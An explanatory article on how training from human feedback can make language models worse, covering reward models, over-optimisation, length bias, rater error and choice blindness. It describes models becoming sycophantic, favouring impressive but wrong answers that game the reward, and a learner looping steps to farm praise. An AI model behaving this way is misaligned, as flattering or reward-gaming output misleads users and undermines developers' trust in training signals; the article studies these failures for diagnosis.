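# When human feedback makes a trained model worse

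## How are models trained on human feedback, and what counts as making one worse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn an actor's goals from its behaviour. RLHF is best known for turning language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, into chat assistants.

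Training on human feedback usually makes a model more useful, but it can also do damage. Researchers have reported models that, after this training, were more flattering, more confident in wrong answers, more repetitive, or better at seeming right than at being right. In many of these cases, it is hard to tell whether the human judgements or something else in training caused the change.

### The training sequence

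Training begins with pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

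Their remedy became the template for the field, and they named the resulting models InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. We write π0(y|x) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives response y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and π0 is the base policy, the model just before preference training.

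The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs at a time for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred output. Casper and colleagues point out that comparisons are practical because judging an answer can be easier than writing one, and because nobody has to write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

A pile of rankings cannot score a new response, so the next step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x,y). The usual link between that number and the rankings is the Bradley–Terry model:

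P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The log-odds of a rater choosing the first response equal the difference between the two scores. With equal scores, each response has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. Because each response has a single score, the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*,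 that human preferences are sometimes circular.

The last step trains the policy π against the reward model. Training on the score alone could carry the policy towards text unlike anything the raters judged, where the scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from π0:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π0)

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, so a larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty. Many other papers multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

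For each prompt the problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we write π* for the right-hand side. Substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence shows that the objective equals (1/β)·log Z(x) − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

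The trained policy is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and B scores two points higher. At β = 1, B's share rises to 45 per cent. At β = 2 it reaches 86 per cent, and as β grows without limit it approaches 100 per cent. An answer with zero probability under π0 stays at zero whatever its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, puts this informally, saying that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

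Training only approximates the formula. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and slightly adjusts the parameters. Shapira and colleagues observe that PPO approaches the exact solution when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Theorists still rely mainly on the formula here, because it lets them study training by asking which of the base policy's own responses earn high reward.

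### Two other ways to use the comparisons

A reward model can also steer outputs without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy draws N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. N, like β in training, controls how strongly the reward model shifts the outputs. With N = 16, the chance that the chosen response is in the top tenth of the base policy's responses by reward is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 per cent. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that best-of-N stays much closer to the original model in KL divergence than algorithms such as PPO do.

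Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the training and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the closed-form solution and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = (1/β)·log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + (1/β)·log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. That leaves an expression for the rater's choice in terms of the policy alone, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as though it were the reward model. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the largest effect on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO and RLHF aim at the same solution in theory, but DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while PPO uses scores for new responses from the policy as it changes, and the two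 methods can produce different policies in practice.

### Quality, approval and the score

None of these formulas includes true utility, u, which is how good a response is by the standard developers care about, such as whether a piece of medical advice is correct. Raters do not observe u. They judge the text in front of them in limited time, and the learned reward, r, estimates those judgements from a finite sample. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can bring r closer to the raters' judgements, but it does not reduce the gap between those judgements and u.

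Ouyang and colleagues measured how well their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who rated answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72 per cent of the time, and the choices of contractors left out of training 70 per cent of the time. The models therefore matched the raters tolerably well, but these figures do not show whether the raters were right, and one of the paper's examples suggests that they sometimes were not. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so contractors may have favoured answers that hedged,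 and the reward model may have learned to score such answers highly.

Who does the judging also matters. Annotator feedback comes from people hired to compare responses. They follow written guidelines, but they did not write the prompts and cannot see what the answer is for, so they may misread what the user wanted. User feedback comes from the people talking to the model, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or what Lambert calls implicit feedback, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab. Users know what they wanted, but nobody selects or instructs them, and Casper and colleagues warn that companies that take free data from their product's users may get biased or even deliberately poisoned labels.

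Developers have used both kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means endorsing a user's false or unsound belief.

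### Worse than what?

A claim that feedback made a model worse needs a point of comparison, and three are common. Suppose a developer tracks the share of correct answers during preference training. The base policy scores 60 per cent, the model midway through training scores 72, and the finished model scores 68. A different training method on the same comparisons would have reached 75.

This model is eight points better than its base policy but four points worse than it was at the best point in its own run, because later training undid some of the earlier gains. That pattern is over-optimisation, in which optimising a stand-in for quality makes the true objective, in the phrase Lambert quotes, "get better, then get worse". The model is also seven points short of what the same labels could have delivered. Raheja and Pochhi describe a real version of that last shortfall. PPO tends to beat DPO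 when the preference data lack diversity, because DPO gets no signal about good responses that are missing from its fixed dataset. A model trained with DPO on such data may be better than its base policy and still gain less from the raters' work than it could have.

A model that finishes training worse than the base policy is also worse than the best point of its run, because the run starts from the base policy. A model worse than the best point of its run is also worse than the best model its labels could have produced, because stopping at that point would have used the same labels. Neither implication holds in reverse. When a model falls short of what its labels could have produced, the remedy is a better method. When it has declined from a peak, the remedy is to stop sooner or optimize less. Only when it is worse than the base policy would the developer have done better to skip the feedback.

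All of this assumes a single measure of quality, but whether training makes a model better or worse depends on the measure chosen. Training can raise approval while it lowers accuracy, calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) or the variety of its answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked an open model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training stages and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up afterwards. The preference pairs in that stage came largely from a heuristic and from another language model's judgments, so the result is evidence about preference training in general but only weak evidence about the effect of human raters.

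### The InstructGPT result

Historically, the case that human feedback helps rests on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare its outputs with those of GPT-3, and the contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data showed about the same preference. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation to train, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

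Those comparisons overstate the effect of the feedback because they include gains from the written demonstrations. A fairer test of the preference stage compares InstructGPT with the model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. InstructGPT won about 73 per cent of the time, a large gain in approval over that base policy.

Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Scores on some standard reading and translation tests fell, though mixing pretraining text into the training recovered much of the loss. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the much larger GPT-3. Yet it did slightly worse than the ordinary GPT-3 of its own size on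 TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

### Preference training in 2026

In 2022, the final phase of training relied entirely on the comparisons. It now also includes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rather than a rater checks the answer. *Lecture 5*, from an online course on RLHF, gives a simple example in which a model gets a reward of 1 if it gives 77 as the sum of all primes below 20. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes in 2024 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR; in 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning central to its R1 model; and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often leave out preference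 tuning entirely for tasks that a program can check.

RLHF is still used for tasks that have no checker. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes using RLHF after the training on checkable tasks, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes mixing the two more closely, with each training example going to either a verifier or a reward model. Nvidia also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final Super model then learned from this teacher and from specialist models for reasoning, software and vision. The alignment teacher handled 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30 per cent in the second.

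The link to human judgements can be indirect by this point. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended quality. Its developers used an openly available reward model that another group had trained, and collected no new human labels for the purpose.

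## What decides whether feedback increases or reduces a given behaviour?

Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(βr) and rescales. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the responses that show it get larger multipliers than average, and rarer if they get smaller ones. Shapira and colleagues expressed this as an exact formula that applies to any measurable behaviour, including quality.

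### The covariance identity

Let g(x,y) be any number that describes a response. It could be the response's length in words, or 1 if the response contains an apology and 0 if it does not. Hold the prompt fixed, and write E0 for an average over the base policy's responses and Eπ for an average over the trained policy's. The trained average is a reweighted version of the base average:

Eπ[g] = E0[g·exp(βr)] / Z, where Z = E0[exp(βr)]

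Subtracting E0[g] from both sides gives

Eπ[g] − E0[g] = (E0[g·exp(βr)] − E0[g]·E0[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov0(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The expression in brackets is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the behaviour increases. The result holds for any bounded g and any positive β.

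The identity applies regardless of why a response scored well. If accurate answers score highly and also happen to be long, training lengthens the answers even if no rater cares about length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this hitchhiking and isolates it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. Training spread the trait when it was more common among high-quality responses and reduced it when it was more common among low-quality ones.

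The covariance is calculated across responses to the same prompt, so generous scores for every answer to an easy question have no effect. Pooling scores from many prompts to look for an overall correlation with the behaviour is therefore a mistake. The change over a set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, and training can increase a behaviour on some prompts while reducing it on others.

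### Behaviours that are present or absent

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let p be the share of the base policy's responses that show it. Let m1 be the average of exp(βr) among those responses and m0 the average among the rest. Statisticians call these averages exponential moments. The identity becomes

Pπ(g = 1) − p = p(1 − p)·(m1 − m0) / Z, where Z = p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0

Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m1/m0. If that ratio is 3, a behaviour that appears in half of the base policy's responses rises to 75 per cent, while one that appears in 1 per cent of them rises only to about 3 per cent.

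The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues infer that training has little to amplify if the base policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whatever the user believes. This protection weakens as training gets stronger, because m1/m0 can grow without limit as β rises. At a ratio of 1,000, the behaviour that began at 1 per cent reaches 91 per cent.

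When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the identity reduces to

Eπ[g] − E0[g] ≈ β·Cov0(g, r)

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the right-hand side is β·p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between responses with the behaviour and responses without it. Under light training, comparing these two averages is therefore enough to tell whether the behaviour will increase or decrease. Shapira and colleagues used this comparison to predict the prompts on which optimisation would increase sycophancy.

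When training is heavy, two averages are not enough to predict whether the behaviour will increase or decrease. The exponential grows so quickly that a few very high scores can outweigh all the others and reverse the direction of the change.

### When the behaviour is quality itself

Setting g equal to true utility, u, shows that feedback lowers the average quality of answers to a prompt if and only if Cov0(u, exp(βr)) is negative. This can happen even when quality and reward are positively correlated.

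Suppose the base policy gives one of three answers to a question. Half the time it gives a good, plain answer. Most of the rest of the time it gives a bad, plain answer, which raters recognise as bad. Occasionally it gives a bad answer that looks impressive, and raters like that one best.

| Answer | u | r | Share at β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
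| Bad, plain | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Bad, impressive | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Average reward | | | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.64 |

Only the good answer has any utility, so average utility equals the good answer's share, shown in the top row of the table. Under the base policy, Cov(u, r) = 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.65 = +0.175. The good answer scores 1 and the bad answers average 0.3, so a developer who checked this reward against quality would find that the two are positively correlated.

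Light training raises average utility from 0.50 to 0.55 at β = 0.5, mostly because the good answer becomes more common and the bad, plain one less common. Utility then falls to 0.48 by β = 1 and 0.15 by β = 2, although average reward rises throughout.

The identity explains the reversal. At β = 1, the covariance between u and exp(r) is −0.048 and Z is 2.81, so training changes average utility by −0.017. Training starts to do net harm where average utility falls back to 0.50. With k = exp(β), average utility equals 0.50 when k³ − 10k + 9 = 0, which factors into (k − 1)(k² + k − 9) = 0. The root k = 1 corresponds to the base policy. The other positive root is k ≈ 2.54, or β ≈ 0.93, and beyond it the model is worse than before training.

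Shapira and colleagues show that the slope of Eπ[g] at any β is the covariance of g and r under the policy at that β, rather than under the base policy. In this example, the covariance starts at +0.175, shrinks as the impressive answer becomes more likely, and crosses zero at β ≈ 0.50. Quality peaks at that point, and further training lowers it.

The example is one case of a construction in the paper's appendix. One group of responses always scores 1. In the other group, a fraction η scores R, where R is greater than 1, and the rest score 0. If ηR is below 1, light training favours the first group, but strong enough training always favours the second. The example uses η = 0.1 and R = 3.

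Swapping which group is good reverses the pattern, so quality falls at first and later recovers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists this pattern alongside steady improvement, steady decline, and a rise followed by a fall.

### Best-of-N depends on ranks

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the identity, with the reward's rank in place of its size. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. A response beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1), if there are no ties. Shapira and colleagues derive from this that

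E_N[g] − E0[g] = N·Cov0(g, U^(N−1))

where E_N is the average over the responses that best-of-N returns. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-ranked responses, so these come to determine the result.

In the three-answer example, best-of-N returns the good answer when the N draws include at least one good answer and no impressive one. The probability of this is 0.95^N − 0.45^N, which rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to a peak of 0.77 at N = 4, then first falls below 0.50 at N = 14. Raising the impressive answer's reward from 3 to 30 would not change these probabilities, because the ranking would stay the same. In training, however, it would make Cov(u, r) equal to −0.5, so even slight optimisation for the reward would lower quality.

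Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N using a curve that shows the average true utility of responses at each reward rank. They prove that a larger N never hurts if the curve never falls as rank rises. If the curve does fall, where it falls determines how large N must be before any damage appears. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1 per cent by reward, so best-of-N can select poor responses even when the reward model ranks nearly all responses correctly. In the three-answer example, the curve rises from 0 to 1, then drops back to 0 at the 95th percentile.

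### A reward that equals quality, and one that only partly does

Some rewards can never do this kind of harm. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives each response a probability q of being acceptable to the user and first assumes that the reward equals q. Under that assumption, training never lowers welfare, for any β and any fixed objective that does not penalise higher q.

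The proof uses the covariance again. For any threshold t, let g be 1 when q is at least t and 0 otherwise. Neither g nor exp(βq) falls as q rises, so their covariance cannot be negative, and the share of responses at or above t cannot fall after training. This holds for every threshold, which is a stronger result than a higher average. A product that shows only answers above some standard can therefore show at least as large a share of its answers after training as before.

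Gans assumes more about the reward than the proof needs. The proof would work with any reward that increases with quality among the responses to a given prompt, even if its scale is badly distorted. The requirement that the objective stay fixed still matters, and Gans separately shows what a model can lose when the objective changes.

Gans then lets the reward be a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here s is a spurious feature that earns reward without making a response more acceptable, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on true quality. Training now multiplies the probability of responses with quality q by a factor proportional to

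exp(αβq)·m(q)

where m(q) is the base policy's average of exp((1 − α)βs) among responses of that quality. If s is unrelated to q, then m(q) is constant and drops out. Training then has the same effect on quality as a perfect reward with a weaker push, αβ in place of β. For average quality to fall, the spurious feature must be strong enough among worse responses that the whole product decreases over some range of q.

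An example in the paper's appendix meets this condition with α = 0.6.

| Completion | Base probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a positive covariance under the base policy because the first two completions have most of the probability, and the more acceptable of the two gets the higher reward. The third completion is the least acceptable but has the highest reward by a small margin. As β grows without limit, the policy converges on the third completion, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

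With these numbers, average acceptability rises to about 0.86 near β = 29 and drops below its starting value only at about β = 121. These values of β are large partly because the rewards are so close together. Multiplying every reward by ten would divide both values by ten, so β means little without the spread of the rewards. The example shows only that strong enough optimisation of this imperfect reward does harm, while weaker optimisation improves average acceptability over a wide range of β.

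### From the formula to a real training run

The training identity describes an ideal policy that no language model matches exactly. Khalaf and colleagues point out that even choosing the next word from this policy would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, whose number grows exponentially with length. The ideal policy can also adjust its responses to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one affects its behaviour on others.

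Soubki and colleagues use the probabilities that a network actually assigns, rather than those at the ideal optimum. For each response, let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the update does not introduce responses that were previously impossible, the average of ω under the old policy is 1, and the change in any behaviour is Cov(g, ω) under that policy. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Setting ω = exp(βr)/Z gives the identity of Shapira and colleagues. The equation gains a second term if the way a behaviour is scored changes during training, as it can when researchers measure something inside the network.

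They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct, and no human feedback was used. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, some of the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This happened in one of three runs when 50 per cent of the training suggestions were right, and in two of three at both 75 and 90 per cent. The sum of the covariances over training was within 0.016 of the measured change in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model.

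The ideal formula would have predicted the wrong direction of change on those test questions. Repeating a wrong suggestion earns no reward, so a policy free to treat each question separately would give that answer less often. The network seems to have learned a general habit of trusting suggestions, which earned reward on most of its training questions. Gans's guarantee also applies only to the ideal policy, so a reward that is correct on every training prompt does not ensure that a real network improves on every prompt.

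The equation with ω closes that gap only after the update, because the probability ratios aren't known until then. Soubki and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. Best-of-N is easier to predict because it leaves the network unchanged and the formula describes the sampling procedure exactly.

Even there, predicting a change in quality requires measuring u. This is harder than counting apologies, because true quality is what developers wanted the raters to judge in the first place. Gui and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness, with 32 responses to each prompt. For each task, they used half the data to look for a drop in correctness among the highest-scoring responses and, if they found one, to choose a limit on N. They used the other half to test whether the limit helped. Drops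 were rare and occurred only in code generation. The check predicted fairly reliably where a limit would help, but the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well.

These results cover selection from at most 32 responses, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can establish what will happen at a larger N. The three-answer example shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Someone who draws 20 answers from that base policy has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no impressive one, and so of seeing only answers whose reward equals their true utility.

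## Which mistakes by raters reach the trained model, and which average out?

Some raters sometimes click the wrong button, and some always pick the longer answer. Both put wrong labels into the data, but a developer can mostly make up for stray clicks by collecting more labels. A consistent preference for longer answers can make the reward model rank the worse of two answers higher, and more labels with the same bias will not correct this.

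### The arithmetic of error

Suppose 90 per cent of well-informed raters prefer the better of two answers, and random slips then reverse one label in five. The share of labels that favour the better answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of that share, so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher. If p is the true share and ε the rate of random flips, the recorded share p′ obeys

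p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Any flip rate below one half therefore moves the share towards 50% but not past it. Flips do mean that a developer needs more labels. With ε = 0.2 and a close pair, it takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels as it would without flips to be equally sure which answer is ahead.

In a harder example, 70 per cent of raters are attentive, and 60 per cent of those prefer the correct answer. The other 30 per cent of raters ignore the content and pick the longer answer, which here is wrong. The correct answer's expected share of the labels is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and its log-odds are −0.32. With 101 labels, the chance that a majority favours the correct answer is about 5 per cent. With 1,001 labels it is below one in a million, so the extra data only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

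The biased group reverses the order whenever its share of raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is about 17 per cent when p is 0.6 and 44 per cent when p is 0.9, so a bias does most of its damage on questions that attentive raters find difficult.

When the correct answer is the longer one, the same raters raise its share to 0.72. These prompts do not cancel out the ones where the correct answer is shorter, because a reward model can score length separately. If the correct answer is longer half the time, the reward model fits both kinds of prompt by giving an answer 0.31 points for being correct and 0.63 for being longer. Length then counts about twice as much as correctness, even though only 30 per cent of the raters habitually prefer longer answers.

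Agreement between raters is a poor test of which mistakes reach the trained model, because raters can agree by making the same mistake. Contractors who all judged by length alone, for example, would agree perfectly. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair of responses had one right choice and all disagreement came from independent slips, each contractor would have erred on about 16 per cent of pairs, but that estimate leaves out any mistakes they shared.

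### Length

Length bias has been documented in language models for longer than any other bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. The first, WebGPT, contains long answers to open questions, labelled by human annotators. The second, Stack, takes its labels from upvotes on technical forums. The labels in the third, RLCD, came from prompting a language model to write a better and a worse reply. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

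| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
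| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The top two rows are compatible, even though raters only slightly preferred longer WebGPT answers and the reward closely followed length among eight responses to the same prompt. A correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not the size of the length bonus. On its own, a 56 to 44 split justifies a gap of only 0.23 points, but that gap can still account for most of the variation if the reward model has learned little else. This one predicted held-out choices correctly only 61.5 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through reward-model training and found that the model's predictions stayed uncertain for most of them. The pairs it came to predict confidently mostly fitted the rule "longer is better", and its confident errors usually followed the same rule.

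To see how much of the benefit depended on length, the researchers dropped the learned reward and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. This did about as well as the real reward, as the last two rows show. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of people, and they may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers averaging 141 tokens, which won only 48 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56 per cent with an average of 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Some of what the raters rewarded as length may therefore have been real detail.

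They also tried to remove the length bias from the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the standard PPO model's answers 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD the correlation between reward and length barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the reward model trained on the balanced data was right on only 52.6 per cent of pairs, close to guessing.

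### Errors that no single rater made

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built pairs that differed mainly in one of these features. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to add jargon, for example, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

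For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided. Four open reward models trained on the same collection, Skywork, disagreed with that majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average. The rate was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for lists, which the reward models strongly favoured and people also liked.

The 39.4 per cent figure probably overstates the reward models' error. If 60 per cent of people would prefer one response, a panel of three still votes for the other about 35 per cent of the time, so even a reward model that always picked the true majority's preference would often seem wrong on close pairs. A more reliable comparison is how often people and reward models each chose the altered response. Those rates differed by 20.5 percentage points on average.

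Some of the gap may have come from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet jargon counted for less with people once the rewriting had isolated it. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that features in ordinary data often occur alongside other qualities. For example, a technical answer may well have been the more expert one, in which case the rater who chose it made no mistake. The comparisons didn't separate jargon from expertise, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't either.

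To correct this, they added comparisons that do separate them. They took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to include it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner to the rewrite. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

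Disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, and over sycophancy from 40.6 to 44.4. The reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophantic answers less than people did. Every added example nonetheless trained them to associate the feature with the rejected answer, which creates a systematic error wherever people have good reason to like the feature. A developer using this method needs to measure human preferences for each feature first. The study also did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so the method's effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

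### Choice blindness

The arithmetic above assumes that raters already have a preference, which they record well or badly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a trick from psychology to test how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

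People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. In 21 per cent of cases, they defended the response they had not chosen, using details from its text. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". In another 34.5 per cent, people did not object but their justification fitted the response they had chosen, so they still had some memory of the choice. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to match to either response.

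The experiment undermines the practice of checking labels by asking raters to explain them. It does not show that the stored labels are wrong, because the swap came after raters had chosen, when an ordinary labelling platform would already have recorded the correct click. The results also hint that many preferences are weak enough to change on another day, but Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

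Language models used as raters have different weaknesses from people. Wu had fifteen models judge 200 pairs of responses, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. Some of this resistance came from rereading their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, though six models still caught nearly every false statement. When told instead that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the models gave way in a median of 91 per cent of cases. Automated judges that never receive a reply avoid that pressure, but they may still share a systematic preference. The AI evaluators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers roughly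 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half for people.

### Learners that loop for praise

Feedback can also mislead even when every judgement is sound, because the learner uses it in a way the teacher did not intend. Researchers encountered this problem well before language models, when they had people train simulated animals and robots by rewarding each step.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Most people praise a step towards the house because it is the right step. An algorithm that maximises total reward tries to collect as much of that praise as it can. Suppose each correct step earns one biscuit and a step back loses none. Walking straight home takes four steps and earns four biscuits. A dog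 allowed ten steps can earn seven by stepping back and forward again three times before going in. With no time limit, the dog does best by never going in.

In the first experiment, participants gave feedback on isolated steps, and 36 of the 39 rewarded at least one loop of this kind. On a six-step circuit through the garden and back to the start, the average feedback added up to +1.20, where the highest possible reward for a single step was 1. Averaging over more participants would not have removed that loop.

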